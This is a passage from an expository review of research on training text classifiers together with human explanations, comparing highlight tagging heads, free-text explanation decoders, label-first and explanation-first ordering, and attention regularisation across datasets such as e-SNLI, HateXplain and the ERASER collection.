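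An older method suggests that the sentence weights matter a good deal. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace designed it in 2016 using a convolutional network, which scans a text in short runs of words. The method doesn't learn the two tasks at the same time. It first learns to spot sentences that contain highlights, then trains a label classifier that gives those sentences more weight. In tests by Melamud and colleagues, highlights raised its accuracy from 62.0% to 79.9% with 60 film reviews, a bigger gain than BERT's. On the aviation reports, it beat BERT both with and without highlights.

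### Plain joint training on five tasks

Bhat and colleagues report much smaller gains in their tests of plain joint training. They used five datasets from the ERASER collection: the film reviews, e-SNLI, FEVER (checking claims against documents), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Evidence Inference (judging a treatment's effect from a medical trial article). The table shows F1 scores for labels. The "full method" column gives results for joint training with unlabelled texts and several extra losses added.

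| Dataset | 100 labels per class: labels only | 100 per class: joint training | 100 per class: full method | All training data: labels only | All training data: joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82 | 82 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| e-SNLI | 59 | 61 | 67 | 90 | 90 |
| FEVER | 69 | 70 | 74 | 91 | 91 |
| BoolQ | 52 | 56 | 61 | 62 | 65 |
| Evidence Inference | 41 | 41 | 43 | 53 | 54 |
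| Average | 61 | 62 | 66 | 77 | 79 |

Calculated from the scores for each dataset, the average gain from joint training was 1.4 points with 100 labels per class, 0.4 with a quarter of the data, and 1.2 with all the data. Rounding makes the last gain look larger than the first and hides the middle one, leaving that average at 72. BoolQ supplied more than half of the total gain with 100 labels per class and exactly half with all the data. Its four-point rise with 100 labels per class is weak evidence because its classifier was barely better than guessing in that setting. The film reviews lost a point with a quarter of the data, but no dataset lost accuracy in the other two settings.

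The two studies' results differ most clearly on film reviews. With 200 labelled reviews, adding highlights raised the classifier's score by seven points in Melamud and colleagues' study but did not improve it in Bhat and colleagues'. The sentence weights are one likely reason. Another is that Bhat and colleagues cut each text off at 512 tokens, so an average review loses at least its last 225 words, along with any highlights in them. Their formula also sums the explanation loss over the tokens instead of averaging it. If used as written, it gives the highlights in a 512-token review up to 512 times as much influence as in the other study. The same kind of imbalance made Zaidan and Eisner's classifier worse. The tagging head also learned the task poorly, since its highlights for the reviews had an F1 score of only 18 against the human ones.

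With all the training data, joint training averaged four points higher than an explain-then-predict pipeline, which averaged 75. The pipeline used two BERT models, and the second saw only the words that the first had selected. It scored 17 points lower than joint training on e-SNLI, where dropping a word can change the relation between the sentences. But it scored 17 points higher on Evidence Inference, where the articles are long and the relevant passage is short. Finding that passage may be most of the difficulty in that task.

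The full method uses self-training. A jointly trained teacher model first predicts a label and a highlight for each text in a large unlabelled pool. A student model with the same design then learns from these predictions, with more weight on those the teacher was more confident about. The student's parameters replace the teacher's, the new teacher trains on the human annotations again, and the cycle repeats.

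The student also has three extra losses, which describe what a good highlight should be like:

- **Sufficiency.** The student sees only the words that the teacher highlighted, with the rest masked, and has to predict the label that the teacher chose from the full text.
- **Completeness.** The student sees the text with the highlighted words masked, and should be as unsure of the label as possible.
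- **Coherence.** The loss adds up the number of highlighted words and the number of switches between 0 and 1. Highlighting "blond" and "brown" costs 2 + 4 = 6, while two neighbouring words in the middle of a text would cost 2 + 2 = 4.

With the sufficiency loss alone, the model tended to highlight the entire text, which is sufficient but useless as an explanation. The coherence loss prevents this by penalising long highlights, and the completeness loss made training more stable.

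The extra losses and self-training together raised the average from 62 to 66. In a separate experiment on texts cut to 128 tokens, the score rose from 67 to 75 on film reviews and from 56 to 67 on e-SNLI. Removing the weighting by confidence lowered the film review score by four points, and removing the coherence loss lowered it by two. But self-training can help even without highlights, because it gives the classifier thousands of extra texts. None of these comparisons removes the highlights but keeps self-training, so the rise from 62 to 66 doesn't measure what the highlights contributed. In a cleaner test with only human highlights and no unlabelled texts, the sufficiency and completeness losses did better than a method that regularises BERT's attention.

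### Filling in missing highlights

The simplest way to handle texts with no highlight is to drop the explanation loss for them. In *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, Tang and Surdeanu (2022) instead treat the missing highlight as a latent variable, an unknown to infer during training. Their task is relation extraction, where a classifier decides how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related. In "John was born in London", the relation is city of birth, and the words that show it are "born" and "in".

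The highlights in this experiment come from hand-written rules. If a rule identifies the correct relation in a training sentence, the words it matches become the highlight. On average, the TACRED dataset had about seven rules per relation and the CoNLL04 dataset had about four. The rules supplied highlights for 21% of the training sentences that contain a relation in TACRED and 24% in CoNLL04.

The model first trains only on the sentences with highlights. It then moves on to all the sentences and guesses the missing highlights as it goes. The tagging head scores every word. A score above 0.8 becomes a 1, a score below 0.2 becomes a 0, and the procedure tries both values for anything in between. In "John was born in London", suppose "born" scores 0.86, "in" scores 0.25 and every other word scores below 0.2. That leaves two candidate highlights, "born" and "born in". The procedure keeps the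 candidate c that gives the correct relation R the highest probability:

ĉ = argmax_c p(R | c)

If the relation classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 when given "born" and 0.5 when given "born in", then "born" becomes the highlight for this sentence, and the tagging head trains on it as if a person had supplied it. The number of candidate highlights doubles with each uncertain word. The average fell from 85 per sentence at the start of this stage to 22 after ten passes through the data, as the tagging head became more certain. Training took about six times as long per batch as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model was just as fast.

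The label head in this design uses only the vectors of the tagged words and the two names. The label therefore depends directly on the predicted highlight, as in explain-then-predict, although both heads share an encoder and train together. This means the tagging head is still needed after training.

On TACRED, the F1 score for relations rose from 70.07 to 70.52, which is less than the variation between training runs. On CoNLL04, it rose from 75.78 to 79.46, a statistically significant gain. But a version of the same model that learned to select words without highlights reached 79.11, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come from making the classifier select words, and only about 0.4 points from telling it which words to select. The highlights made more of a difference on TACRED, where the version without them scored 69.14.

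Training with highlights improved the explanations much more than the classification. On TACRED sentences that no rule matched, the words the model tagged agreed with those chosen by human experts with an F1 score of 62, compared with 8 for the version without highlights. Adding rules also helped the explanations more than the classification. Going from about one rule per relation to all seven raised the F1 score for highlights, measured against the words in the rules, from 75 to 96. The score for relations rose only from 69.2 to 71.1, and about half of the rules were enough to reach 70.9. A small number of highlights can evidently teach a model to produce explanations that people recognise, even when the highlights do little to improve its labels.

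### Hate speech, propaganda and medical text

Hate speech has become a common test case because of HateXplain, a dataset of about 19,000 Twitter and Gab posts in which several annotators highlighted the words behind their decision. Saha, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *Rationale-Guided Few-Shot Classification to Detect Abusive Language*, trained BERT on it with one head to predict the label and another to tag the highlighted words. Adding the tagging head did not improve classification. The F1 score stayed at 0.77 with two classes and went from 0.69 to 0.68 with three. Adding a third head to predict which group a post attacks improved the highlights in both settings but not the labels. Regularising attention worked slightly better in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* by Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), which used a different encoder and a similar two-class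 version of the data. It raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.84.

Joint training may have gained so little on HateXplain because the dataset is large and its posts are short. It has around 15,000 training posts, whereas Melamud and colleagues saw their gains with 60 to 400 texts. A classifier also has less trouble finding the words that matter in a short post than in a 700-word review.

Saha and colleagues had more success when they froze the jointly trained model and used it to predict highlights for five other datasets of abusive language. A new classifier then multiplied each token's vector by its predicted highlight score. With 50 labelled posts per class, this raised the average F1 score from 0.62 to 0.67. The gain shrank to two points with 200 posts per class and disappeared with all the data.

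Part of this gain probably comes from the thousands of extra abusive posts the highlight model had trained on. A classifier first trained on another abusive-language dataset, without highlights, reached 0.66. The researchers also gave the highlighted words very low scores and the other words random ones, which reduced F1 by 3% to 15%, depending on the dataset and model. Misleading highlights therefore do harm, but this test doesn't show that correct highlights are better than none.

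Later work has changed how and when the model learns the highlights. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) again adds a weighted explanation loss to the label loss, but predicts each word's importance with a recurrent layer that reads the post in both directions. This layer is meant to stop the scores from jumping between neighbouring words that belong together. Zaidan and Eisner's model also took account of neighbours. The paper reports better detection and explanations on HateXplain. Since the model it builds on already learned from highlights, this is evidence for the new layer and not for using highlights.

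Another option is to learn the highlights first. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes one such method, Masked Rationale Prediction, which Kim, Lee and Sohn introduced in 2022. The encoder receives the text and part of the human highlight, learns to predict the rest of the highlight, and is then fine-tuned on the labels as usual. This avoids balancing two losses, but the second stage can overwrite what the encoder learned in the first.

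*ProBel* (2026) applies joint training to a larger model, fine-tuning a language model with seven billion parameters to detect propaganda, name the technique, mark the words involved and explain the decision. Training on all the tasks together matched or beat separate training in most settings. The largest gains were in classifying English texts, and the model got slightly worse at marking words. This is a better result for labels than Pruthi and colleagues got on propaganda with BERT. But the marked words may have contributed little to the better labels, because the classification tasks also helped one another, and training only on marked words made the model worse at deciding whether a text was propaganda.

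In medicine, highlights can help with labels that are missing from the training documents. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) covers medical coding, the task of assigning standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a clinical record. Its model trains on whole documents and on short passages that support a particular code. In one experiment with 248 training documents, the passages substantially improved the model's performance on codes that none of those documents contained. The share of predicted evidence passages that closely overlapped with human highlights also rose, from 47.0% to 54.2%. The passages work partly as extra training examples, which a tagging head on the same 248 documents could not have supplied.

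The largest medical study is less encouraging. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, had 99,125 highlights from specialists who checked cancer pathology reports. The classifier had to predict the organ where the cancer began, out of 69 possible sites. In preliminary tests, adding each highlight to the training set as a separate short text worked better than using the highlights to label individual tokens or guide attention, so the team used that method in the main experiment.

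Adding 96,679 highlights to 87,252 reports raised the accuracy of a standard encoder from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of new labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. A stronger model started at 90.0% and reached 90.4% with highlights and 90.8% with more reports. If highlighting a text takes about as long as labelling another one, the specialists' time would have been better spent on new reports. The result for film and aviation texts was the opposite, but those classifiers had a few hundred examples, while this one had tens of thousands.

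The data were also poorly suited to a tagging head. Specialists supplied highlights only when they disagreed with an automatic system's first choice, so the highlighted reports were not a typical sample. Processing lost the exact position of each highlight, so the researchers had to mark every place in the report where the same words occurred. About one in six training highlights was only one or two words long. If a specialist had highlighted "breast" in the diagnosis, the tagging head would also have learned to mark it in the patient's history.

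## How does joint training change when explanations are free text?

A free-text explanation needs a different kind of head. A tagging head makes one decision for each token of the input, but a written sentence has to come from a decoder, a network that produces text one word at a time. The explanation loss adds up over the words of the human explanation:

L_explanation = −Σₜ log p(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, x)

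During training, the decoder predicts each word from the annotator's earlier words, but once trained, it continues from the words it has already generated.

Some words train the encoder much more than others. In "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond", grammar alone makes "have" a good guess after "would not". If the decoder gives "have" a probability of 0.9, the word adds only 0.1 to the loss. "Blond" depends on the premise, and at a probability of 0.05 it would add 3.0. Function words and stock phrases mostly train the decoder, so the encoder has to learn from the few words that depend on the input.

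A free-text explanation can carry information that a highlight can't. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, the highlighted words are "woman", "person", "mountain" and "outdoors". The highlight doesn't show that every woman is a person but not the reverse, or that "mountain" corresponds to "outdoors". Sometimes the reason isn't in the input. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but that fact isn't in the sentence. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that only free text can properly justify a "neutral" label in e-SNLI. An annotator can highlight what the hypothesis adds but not its absence from the premise, which the label depends on.

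The same reason can also be worded correctly in many ways, but the loss rewards only the annotator's wording. The annotator could have written instead that blond hair is not brown. Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each test pair, and the third scored only 22.5 against the first two on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases from 0 to 100. Part of the explanation loss therefore measures how well the decoder imitates one person's phrasing.

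A decoder can learn much of the phrasing of explanations without help from the encoder. Camburu and colleagues had workers rewrite the 11% of e-SNLI explanations that were too close to a list of uninformative templates. Even so, Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the dataset's explanations largely follow 28 templates tied to particular labels, such as "X is another form of Y". Memorising these templates lowers the decoder's loss but doesn't improve the classifier.

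### A separate decoder on a shared encoder

Camburu and colleagues built their model around an LSTM encoder, a network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward as it goes. The encoder turns the premise into a vector **u** and the hypothesis into a vector **v**, each with 4,096 numbers. Both heads receive the same features:

**f** = [**u**, **v**, |**u** − **v**|, **u** ⊙ **v**]

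The last two parts of **f** compare the sentences position by position, first by absolute difference and then by product. If **u** begins with 3 and **v** with 1, the four parts of **f** begin with 3, 1, 2 and 3.

The label head is a small network that turns **f** into three probabilities. The explanation head is an LSTM decoder that receives **f** as its starting state and again at every word. By a rough count from the published sizes, this decoder has at least 40 million parameters of its own, compared with 1,538 in the tagging head on BERT.

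The decoder also receives the label, written as a word at the start of the explanation. This is the correct label during training and the classifier's prediction at test time. Supplying the label helps the explanation match it, but probably also weakens the training signal for the encoder. Explanations in e-SNLI almost always reveal the label, and a separate network recovered 96.8% of the labels from the explanations alone. Because the decoder already has the label, the encoder doesn't have to include in **f** the information that determines whether the explanation should say that X is a kind of Y or that X cannot be Y.

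The training loss is a weighted average:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Like Zaidan and Eisner, Camburu and colleagues needed a weight because the explanation loss is a sum over many words. They chose α = 0.6, which corresponds to a loss weight λ of about 0.67 and leaves the two losses on very different scales. The trained model had a perplexity of 10.58, so its uncertainty about each next word was equivalent to a choice among ten or eleven equally likely words. That is a loss of 2.36 per word, or 26 for an 11-word explanation, while a random guess among three labels has a loss of 1.1. After weighting, the explanation contributes about 10.4 and the guessed label about 0.7.

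The two losses would contribute equally at an α of about 0.96, but the researchers tried only values from 0.1 to 0.9. A larger loss does not always produce a larger gradient at the encoder, so explanations did not necessarily dominate training. Still, a smaller weight on them might have changed the result.

The explanations made no difference to accuracy. The team chose the α and decoder size that gave the highest validation accuracy, which was 84.37%, compared with 84.30% for the same classifier without explanations. Averaged over five training runs, test accuracy was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without, and each varied by about 0.25 points between runs. The team trained every model on the full dataset of about 550,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would help when labels are scarce.

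Many of the explanations were also wrong. When the researchers graded the first 100 test examples by hand, the predicted label was right in 80 of them, but only 34.7% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. BLEU did not reveal this problem, because the generated explanations scored 22.4, almost the same as the human ones.

An explain-then-predict version produced better explanations than the joint model but predicted labels less accurately. Its accuracy was 81.7%, and 64.3% of its explanations were correct when the decoder could attend to individual words of the input. The comparison isn't quite fair to joint training, because the researchers chose the explain-then-predict version's settings by how well it predicted explanations. Some of the incorrect explanations look like a template with the wrong words filled in. In one pair, the premise described two people looking through medical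 manuals and the hypothesis described a man eating a sandwich. One of the models explained the contradiction by writing that a person can't be looking at "a medical and a book" at once.

### Did the explanations change the encoder?

A classifier's accuracy can stay the same even when its encoder has learned something new. To test for this, Camburu and colleagues froze the jointly trained encoder and used its sentence vectors for ten other tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. They compared this encoder with one trained only on labels and, as a control, one trained with a decoder that reproduced the premise and hypothesis instead of explaining the label.

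Compared with training on labels alone, also training the model to generate explanations significantly improved results on four tasks and worsened them on one. Training it to reproduce the input sentences instead improved results on two tasks and worsened them on six, so the benefit came from the explanations and not simply from adding a decoder. The benefit was small, though, with accuracy on a test of opinion polarity, for instance, rising from 88.5% to 88.8%.

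Joint training hardly improved natural language inference on new kinds of text. Without further training, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 53.5% on the SICK-E dataset and from 57.0% to 57.2% on MultiNLI, which covers many genres. Both gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. The explanations transferred worse than the labels did. Among examples the model labelled correctly, 30.6% of the explanations were right on SICK-E and only 1.9% on MultiNLI, where most were nonsense or off-topic.

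Developers still use two-headed models, now with a language model instead of the LSTMs. In *CLSGen* (2026), a small label head predicts the label from the vector of the last token in the prompt, before the model writes the explanation. The language model then writes an explanation followed by the label in words, and training adds the two losses. A user who wants only the label probabilities can get them from the label head without waiting for the text.

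### One model that writes both label and explanation

The other main design generates the label and explanation as one text, without separate heads. It builds on T5, a pretrained model with an encoder and a decoder that treats every task as turning one text into another. To classify a film review, T5 writes the word "negative". Narang and colleagues trained it to add an explanation after the label, and called the result WT5, short for "Why, T5?". If the input begins with "explain sentiment:", the output might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". If it begins with "sentiment:", the output is just "negative". Developers can therefore train the model on a mix of texts that have explanations and texts that have only labels.

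Narang and colleagues didn't need to change the loss function, because the usual loss for a piece of text already contains both of the losses in joint training:

−log p(y, e | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

The first term on the right is the label loss and the second is the explanation loss. The explanation loss has a weight of 1, so a typical explanation contributes many more words to the total loss than the label does. There is no α to tune, but adding examples that have only labels shifts the balance towards the label.

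The two tasks also share more of the model than in the two-headed design. The same decoder writes both the explanation and the label, so anything it learns from explanations is at least available for classification. But even the smaller WT5 has 220 million parameters, enough to learn the two kinds of output almost independently.

WT5 reached high accuracy, though explanations may have had little to do with it. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on e-SNLI, compared with the previous best of 91.6%. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, it had an F1 score of 86.6, while a T5 of the same size that didn't write explanations had 87.6. When the team kept all the e-SNLI labels but cut the explanations from hundreds of thousands to 100, accuracy stayed about the same, so the large number of explanations is unlikely to be the reason for the good result.

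WT5 learned to write explanations from only 100 examples. On e-SNLI, it still achieved a higher BLEU score than Camburu and colleagues' model, which was trained on the whole dataset. Highlights were harder to learn in this format, which requires the model to copy out each highlighted phrase. On the film reviews, WT5's highlights matched human ones reasonably well with 1,000 highlighted reviews for training, but hardly at all with about 100. On MultiRC, they matched reasonably well with 10,000 training examples and not at all with fewer. Narang and colleagues suggest that writing out many separate phrases takes more supervision than writing one sentence.

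Human raters judged that 90% of WT5's explanations on e-SNLI supported the predicted label, and that 78% of the annotators' explanations supported the correct label. On CoS-E the figures were 30% and 16%. The low score for CoS-E's human explanations shows how noisy free text can be when annotators face few checks. One annotator wrote "health complications" to explain the answer to a question about what you fill with ink to print. In a later version of the dataset, Wiegreffe and Marasović found the same misspelt sentence about rivers and valleys attached to 529 different questions.

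A text-to-text model can also produce the label and the explanation as two separate outputs. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) put a task word before the input to tell T5 which one to write. They weighted the two losses equally, after tuning for accuracy on each dataset. One version generated the explanation from the input alone, and the other from both the input and the label, as in WT5. They saw no trade-off between accuracy and explanations on e-SNLI and CoS-E, but concluded that existing methods "struggle to learn from human explanations".

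Many models still produce the label and the explanation as separate outputs. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025) marks the input with "[answer]" or "[explain]" and adds the two losses, and *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) includes a similar design with the commands "ANSWER" and "EXPLAIN". Distilling Step-by-Step, which trains small models on explanations written by large ones, also keeps the outputs separate. Separate outputs make it easy to weight the losses and to skip the explanation at test time, but an explanation generated without the predicted label may support a different label.

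### Label first or explanation first?

When one output contains both parts, their order determines what the label can depend on:

| Order | What the model learns | What it must write to get a label |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | p(y \| x) · p(e \| x, y) | The label only |
| Explanation first | p(e \| x) · p(y \| x, e) | The whole explanation, then the label |

Training a model to write the label before the explanation is joint training in the usual sense. The model can stop after writing the label, so classification takes no longer than it would without explanations.

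When the model generates the explanation before the label, the label depends on the explanation. This is a form of explain-then-predict, although the model can still use the original input. Generating the explanation first lets the model work through a difficult case before predicting the label, but a mistake in the explanation can lead to a wrong label.

Putting the explanation first also changes what the model learns from the label loss. During training, the model predicts the label after seeing a human explanation, and Hase and colleagues estimate that these explanations reveal the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. The model can then learn to infer the label from the explanation and make little use of the input. At test time it has only its own explanation, which is often worse than the human one. Neither order guarantees that the explanation describes how the model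 chose the label.

### Can explanations discourage shortcuts?

Explanations are much harder than labels to predict from shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues showed this by training a model on the hypothesis alone, without the premise needed to judge it. On the first 100 test examples, this model still got 66 labels right, compared with 80 for the model given both sentences. But it got only about 7 explanations right, compared with about 28 for the other model. Training a model to explain its labels might therefore make it rely less on shortcuts.

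Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this idea most thoroughly, in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained more than 700 models based on the pretrained text generators T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. For natural language inference, they used 1,000 to 100,000 examples from e-SNLI.

Each example appeared twice in training, once with only the label and once with the label followed by the explanation. In early trials this worked better than using only the longer version, perhaps because training otherwise put too much weight on writing explanations. The researchers put the label first because earlier work had found that fine-tuned models were more accurate with that order.

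Several test sets measured reliance on shortcuts. CAD contains examples that people edited to change the correct label. HANS consists of sentence pairs designed to mislead a classifier that relies on superficial similarities in wording. The "hard" test pairs come from the ordinary test set but contain words that usually go with a label other than the correct one. For instance, in the training data, "sleeping" often signals a contradiction and "outdoors" an entailment.

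The table shows how explanations changed accuracy with 1,000 training examples, in percentage points. The figures after ± are standard errors over five training runs.

| Model | Ordinary test set, labels only | Change on ordinary test set | Change on CAD | Change on HANS | Change on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4% | +0.2 ± 0.2 | +1.0 ± 0.6 | +1.0 ± 0.6 | +1.4 ± 0.5 |
| BART-large | 84.6% | +1.1 ± 0.2 | +1.8 ± 0.3 | +0.4 ± 0.2 | +2.0 ± 0.9 |
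| GPT-2-medium | 66.4% | +1.1 ± 0.7 | +0.8 ± 0.7 | +1.4 ± 0.3 | +3.6 ± 2.2 |
| T5-large | 84.0% | +0.3 ± 0.2 | +0.6 ± 0.5 | −1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.4 ± 1.1 |

Training with explanations improved BART and GPT-2 on every measure here, usually by one or two points. Their gains on HANS mean little in practice, because both models started at 50% to 53%, close to chance on a test with two possible answers. T5-large barely changed on the other measures, but explanations lowered the HANS scores of both T5 models at every training size.

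With larger training sets, explanations lowered accuracy on the hard pairs for most models, with BART-large the main exception. This fits Lippl and Lindsey's finding that joint training on similar but not identical tasks helps only when the main task has few examples. Within the BART and GPT-2 families, larger models generally gained more from explanations than smaller ones.

Results on commonsense questions were less clear. Ross and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 7,598 questions, with explanations of why the correct answer was right. The large BART and GPT-2 models generally improved, but the smaller ones and both T5 models tended to rely more on shortcuts when trained on all the questions. Most of the gains on hard questions were no bigger than their standard errors.

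No later study has repeated this experiment exactly. The closest is *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023), which planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version of e-SNLI, every training pair labelled as an entailment was above a length threshold and every other pair was below it, but the test data had no such pattern. Each training set had 1,000 examples, and the models wrote the explanation before the label.

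The table shows accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). The columns for planted shortcuts show averages over four kinds of shortcut.

| Task | No planted shortcut: labels only | No planted shortcut: with explanations | Planted shortcut: labels only | Planted shortcut: with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (entailment or not) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| CREAK (checking claims) | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
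| SBIC (offensive posts) | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| ComVE (which sentence makes sense) | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

Explanations helped a lot on the two tasks where the planted shortcuts had done the most damage. Without a planted shortcut, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. Model size mattered here too. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained an average of less than two points when there was a shortcut and lost 13 when there wasn't. The base versions of T5 and BART, which are even smaller, relied less on the shortcuts but didn't become more accurate.

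These gains are much larger than those of Ross and colleagues, but each planted shortcut predicted the training label perfectly. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one shortcut on e-SNLI, explanations helped only once its correlation with the label exceeded 0.8. Few shortcuts in real data are that reliable. The model also wrote the explanation before the label, so the improvement may have come from writing the explanation at test time rather than from what the model learned by sharing parameters.

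In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested models that write the label first on 19 datasets unlike their training data, including HANS. They didn't train any models on labels alone, so their results can't show whether explanations helped. The results do suggest that training often doesn't require a large number of explanations. T5-large classified the new datasets about as well after training on a few examples per class as after training on all of e-SNLI. OLMo, a language model with seven billion parameters, wrote worse explanations after training on the full dataset. Human raters gave those explanations an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 after training on 128 examples per class. Yang and colleagues suspect that so much training on one dataset made OLMo forget some of what it had learned.

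### Highlights and free text compared

Free-text explanations probably take longer to collect than highlights. Hartmann and Sonntag expected this, but found no study that had timed both.

| | Highlights | Free-text explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation head | A small tagging head, with 1,538 parameters on BERT | A decoder with millions of parameters, or a text-to-text model that also writes the label |
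| Explanation loss | One yes-or-no decision per input token | One choice from the whole vocabulary per word of the explanation |
| Information carried | Which input words matter | How the words are related, and facts that the input leaves out |
| Annotation effort | Typically about twice the time needed for labels alone | Probably more than for highlights, but without a direct comparison |
| Typical failure | The model learns which words matter but not which label they support | The decoder learns stock phrases that don't help the classifier |

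## Does joint training need more examples than regularisation?

Attention regularisation, the main alternative to joint training for highlights, adds a penalty to the label loss when the classifier's attention differs from the human highlight.

BERT uses attention to combine information from different words. In each layer, a token's new vector comes largely from a weighted average over all the tokens in the layer below. The weights, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1. The smaller BERT computes 12 sets of them in every layer, one for each "attention head". These heads are unrelated to the label and explanation heads.

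Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, penalised the last layer's weights for the marker at the start of the text, averaged over the attention heads. The label head reads the marker's vector, so these weights control how much each token's vector contributes to the label. The target gives every highlighted token an equal share of the attention and every other token almost none. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they move apart:

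L = L_label + λ · KL(target ‖ attention)

KL(target ‖ attention) ≈ −log m − (1/m) · Σⱼ log αⱼ

Here m is the number of highlighted tokens, αⱼ is the attention on token j, and the sum covers only the highlighted tokens. (The paper prints a minus sign before the penalty. This looks like a misprint, since the text describes the aim as reducing the divergence.)

In the example of the blond child, the highlighted words are "blond" and "brown", so the target is 0.5 for each. The table shows the penalty for four ways of spreading attention over the 16 words.

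| Attention on "blond" | Attention on "brown" | Attention on the other 14 words | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 2.08 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In both the second and third rows, highlighted words get half the attention, but the penalty is almost three times as large when "blond" gets nearly all of that half. Bhat and colleagues criticise the penalty's assumption that every highlighted word deserves equal attention. If an annotator marks "the romance was enchanting", the penalty favours "the" as much as "enchanting".

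### Why a penalty might work sooner

Attention regularisation changes the attention weights, which the classifier already uses. BERT gives each token a score and rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a single attention head, the gradient of the penalty with respect to a token's score is its attention weight minus its target. If all 16 words start with equal attention and training could adjust the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the scores of "blond" and "brown" by 0.44 each and lower the others by 0.06. The two words' combined share of the attention would rise from 12.5% to 19%, and the label head would immediately receive a different vector.

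Joint training affects the label less directly than regularisation does. A new tagging head starts with random parameters, and the gradient passes through them to reach the encoder, so the encoder's first changes go in fairly arbitrary directions. The head can also reduce much of its loss without the encoder learning anything. A head that gives every word a 50% chance of being highlighted has a loss of 0.69 per word. If it learns only that annotators highlighted about 8% of the words in the film reviews, and predicts that rate for every word, its loss falls to 0.29, even though the model still can't tell "enchanting" from "film". Anything the encoder learns after that must still reach the marker's vector before it can affect the label.

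This account is an inference from the equations. Pruthi and colleagues likewise suggest that joint training needs more examples because it has to learn to tag words, but they don't report how well their model learned this. Kamp and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why joint training gave weaker results. The tagging head may not learn enough from the highlights, or the label head may not make full use of what the shared parameters have learned.

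Bhat and colleagues' results partly support both. On film reviews, the F1 score for highlights was 18 with 200 training reviews and 41 with all 1,600, and joint training improved the labels only at the larger size. On FEVER, the claim-checking dataset, highlights reached an F1 score of 80 with all the data, but the label score stayed at 91. Learning to tag highlights may be necessary for joint training to improve the labels, but it isn't sufficient.

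### The direct comparison

Pruthi and colleagues wanted to measure an explanation's quality by how much it helps a "student" model that sees it only during training. Most of their experiments used explanations from another model, but they first tested both training methods on human explanations in two tasks, one using the highlighted film reviews from 2007 and the other question answering.

Their joint model has much the same design as the earlier model for extracting evidence, with a linear label head and a conditional random field on top of a shared BERT. This time, the goal was more accurate labels.

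The table shows accuracy on film reviews.

| Training method | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Joint training | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

Regularisation beat training on labels alone by 6.0 points with 600 reviews, but by only 2.9 points with 1,200. Joint training did slightly worse than labels alone at the smallest size, then beat it by 1.0 and 1.4 points as the number of reviews grew. Its gain was still growing at the largest size, which would be expected if the tagging task takes many examples to learn.

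Joint training's gains may be too small to distinguish from chance. Training used 1,200 of the dataset's 2,000 reviews, leaving at most 800 for testing. Even with all 800, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. Regularisation's six-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

The question-answering task used the QED dataset, which pairs each question with a passage. Annotators marked which phrases in the question and passage refer to the same thing. For example, one question is about who voices Mabel on *Gravity Falls*, and its passage lists the actress Kristen Schaal's roles. The annotator linked "mabel" in the question to "Mabel Pines" in the passage, and "gravity falls" to "Gravity Falls".

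Joint training and attention regularisation can't use these links directly. The researchers converted them into a highlight by giving every linked word a 1, which discards the information about which phrases match. They also tested a third method, an alignment loss that keeps the links:

L_alignment = −λ · log[(1/K) · Σₖ α(φₖ → πₖ)]

Here K is the number of links, φₖ is a phrase in the question, πₖ is the matching phrase in the passage, and α is the average attention from φₖ to πₖ in BERT's last layer. The loss falls as attention from "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" increases. The table shows F1 scores for the answers.

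| Training method | 500 questions | 1,500 questions | 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Joint training | 29.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Attention regularisation | 31.2 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Alignment loss | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

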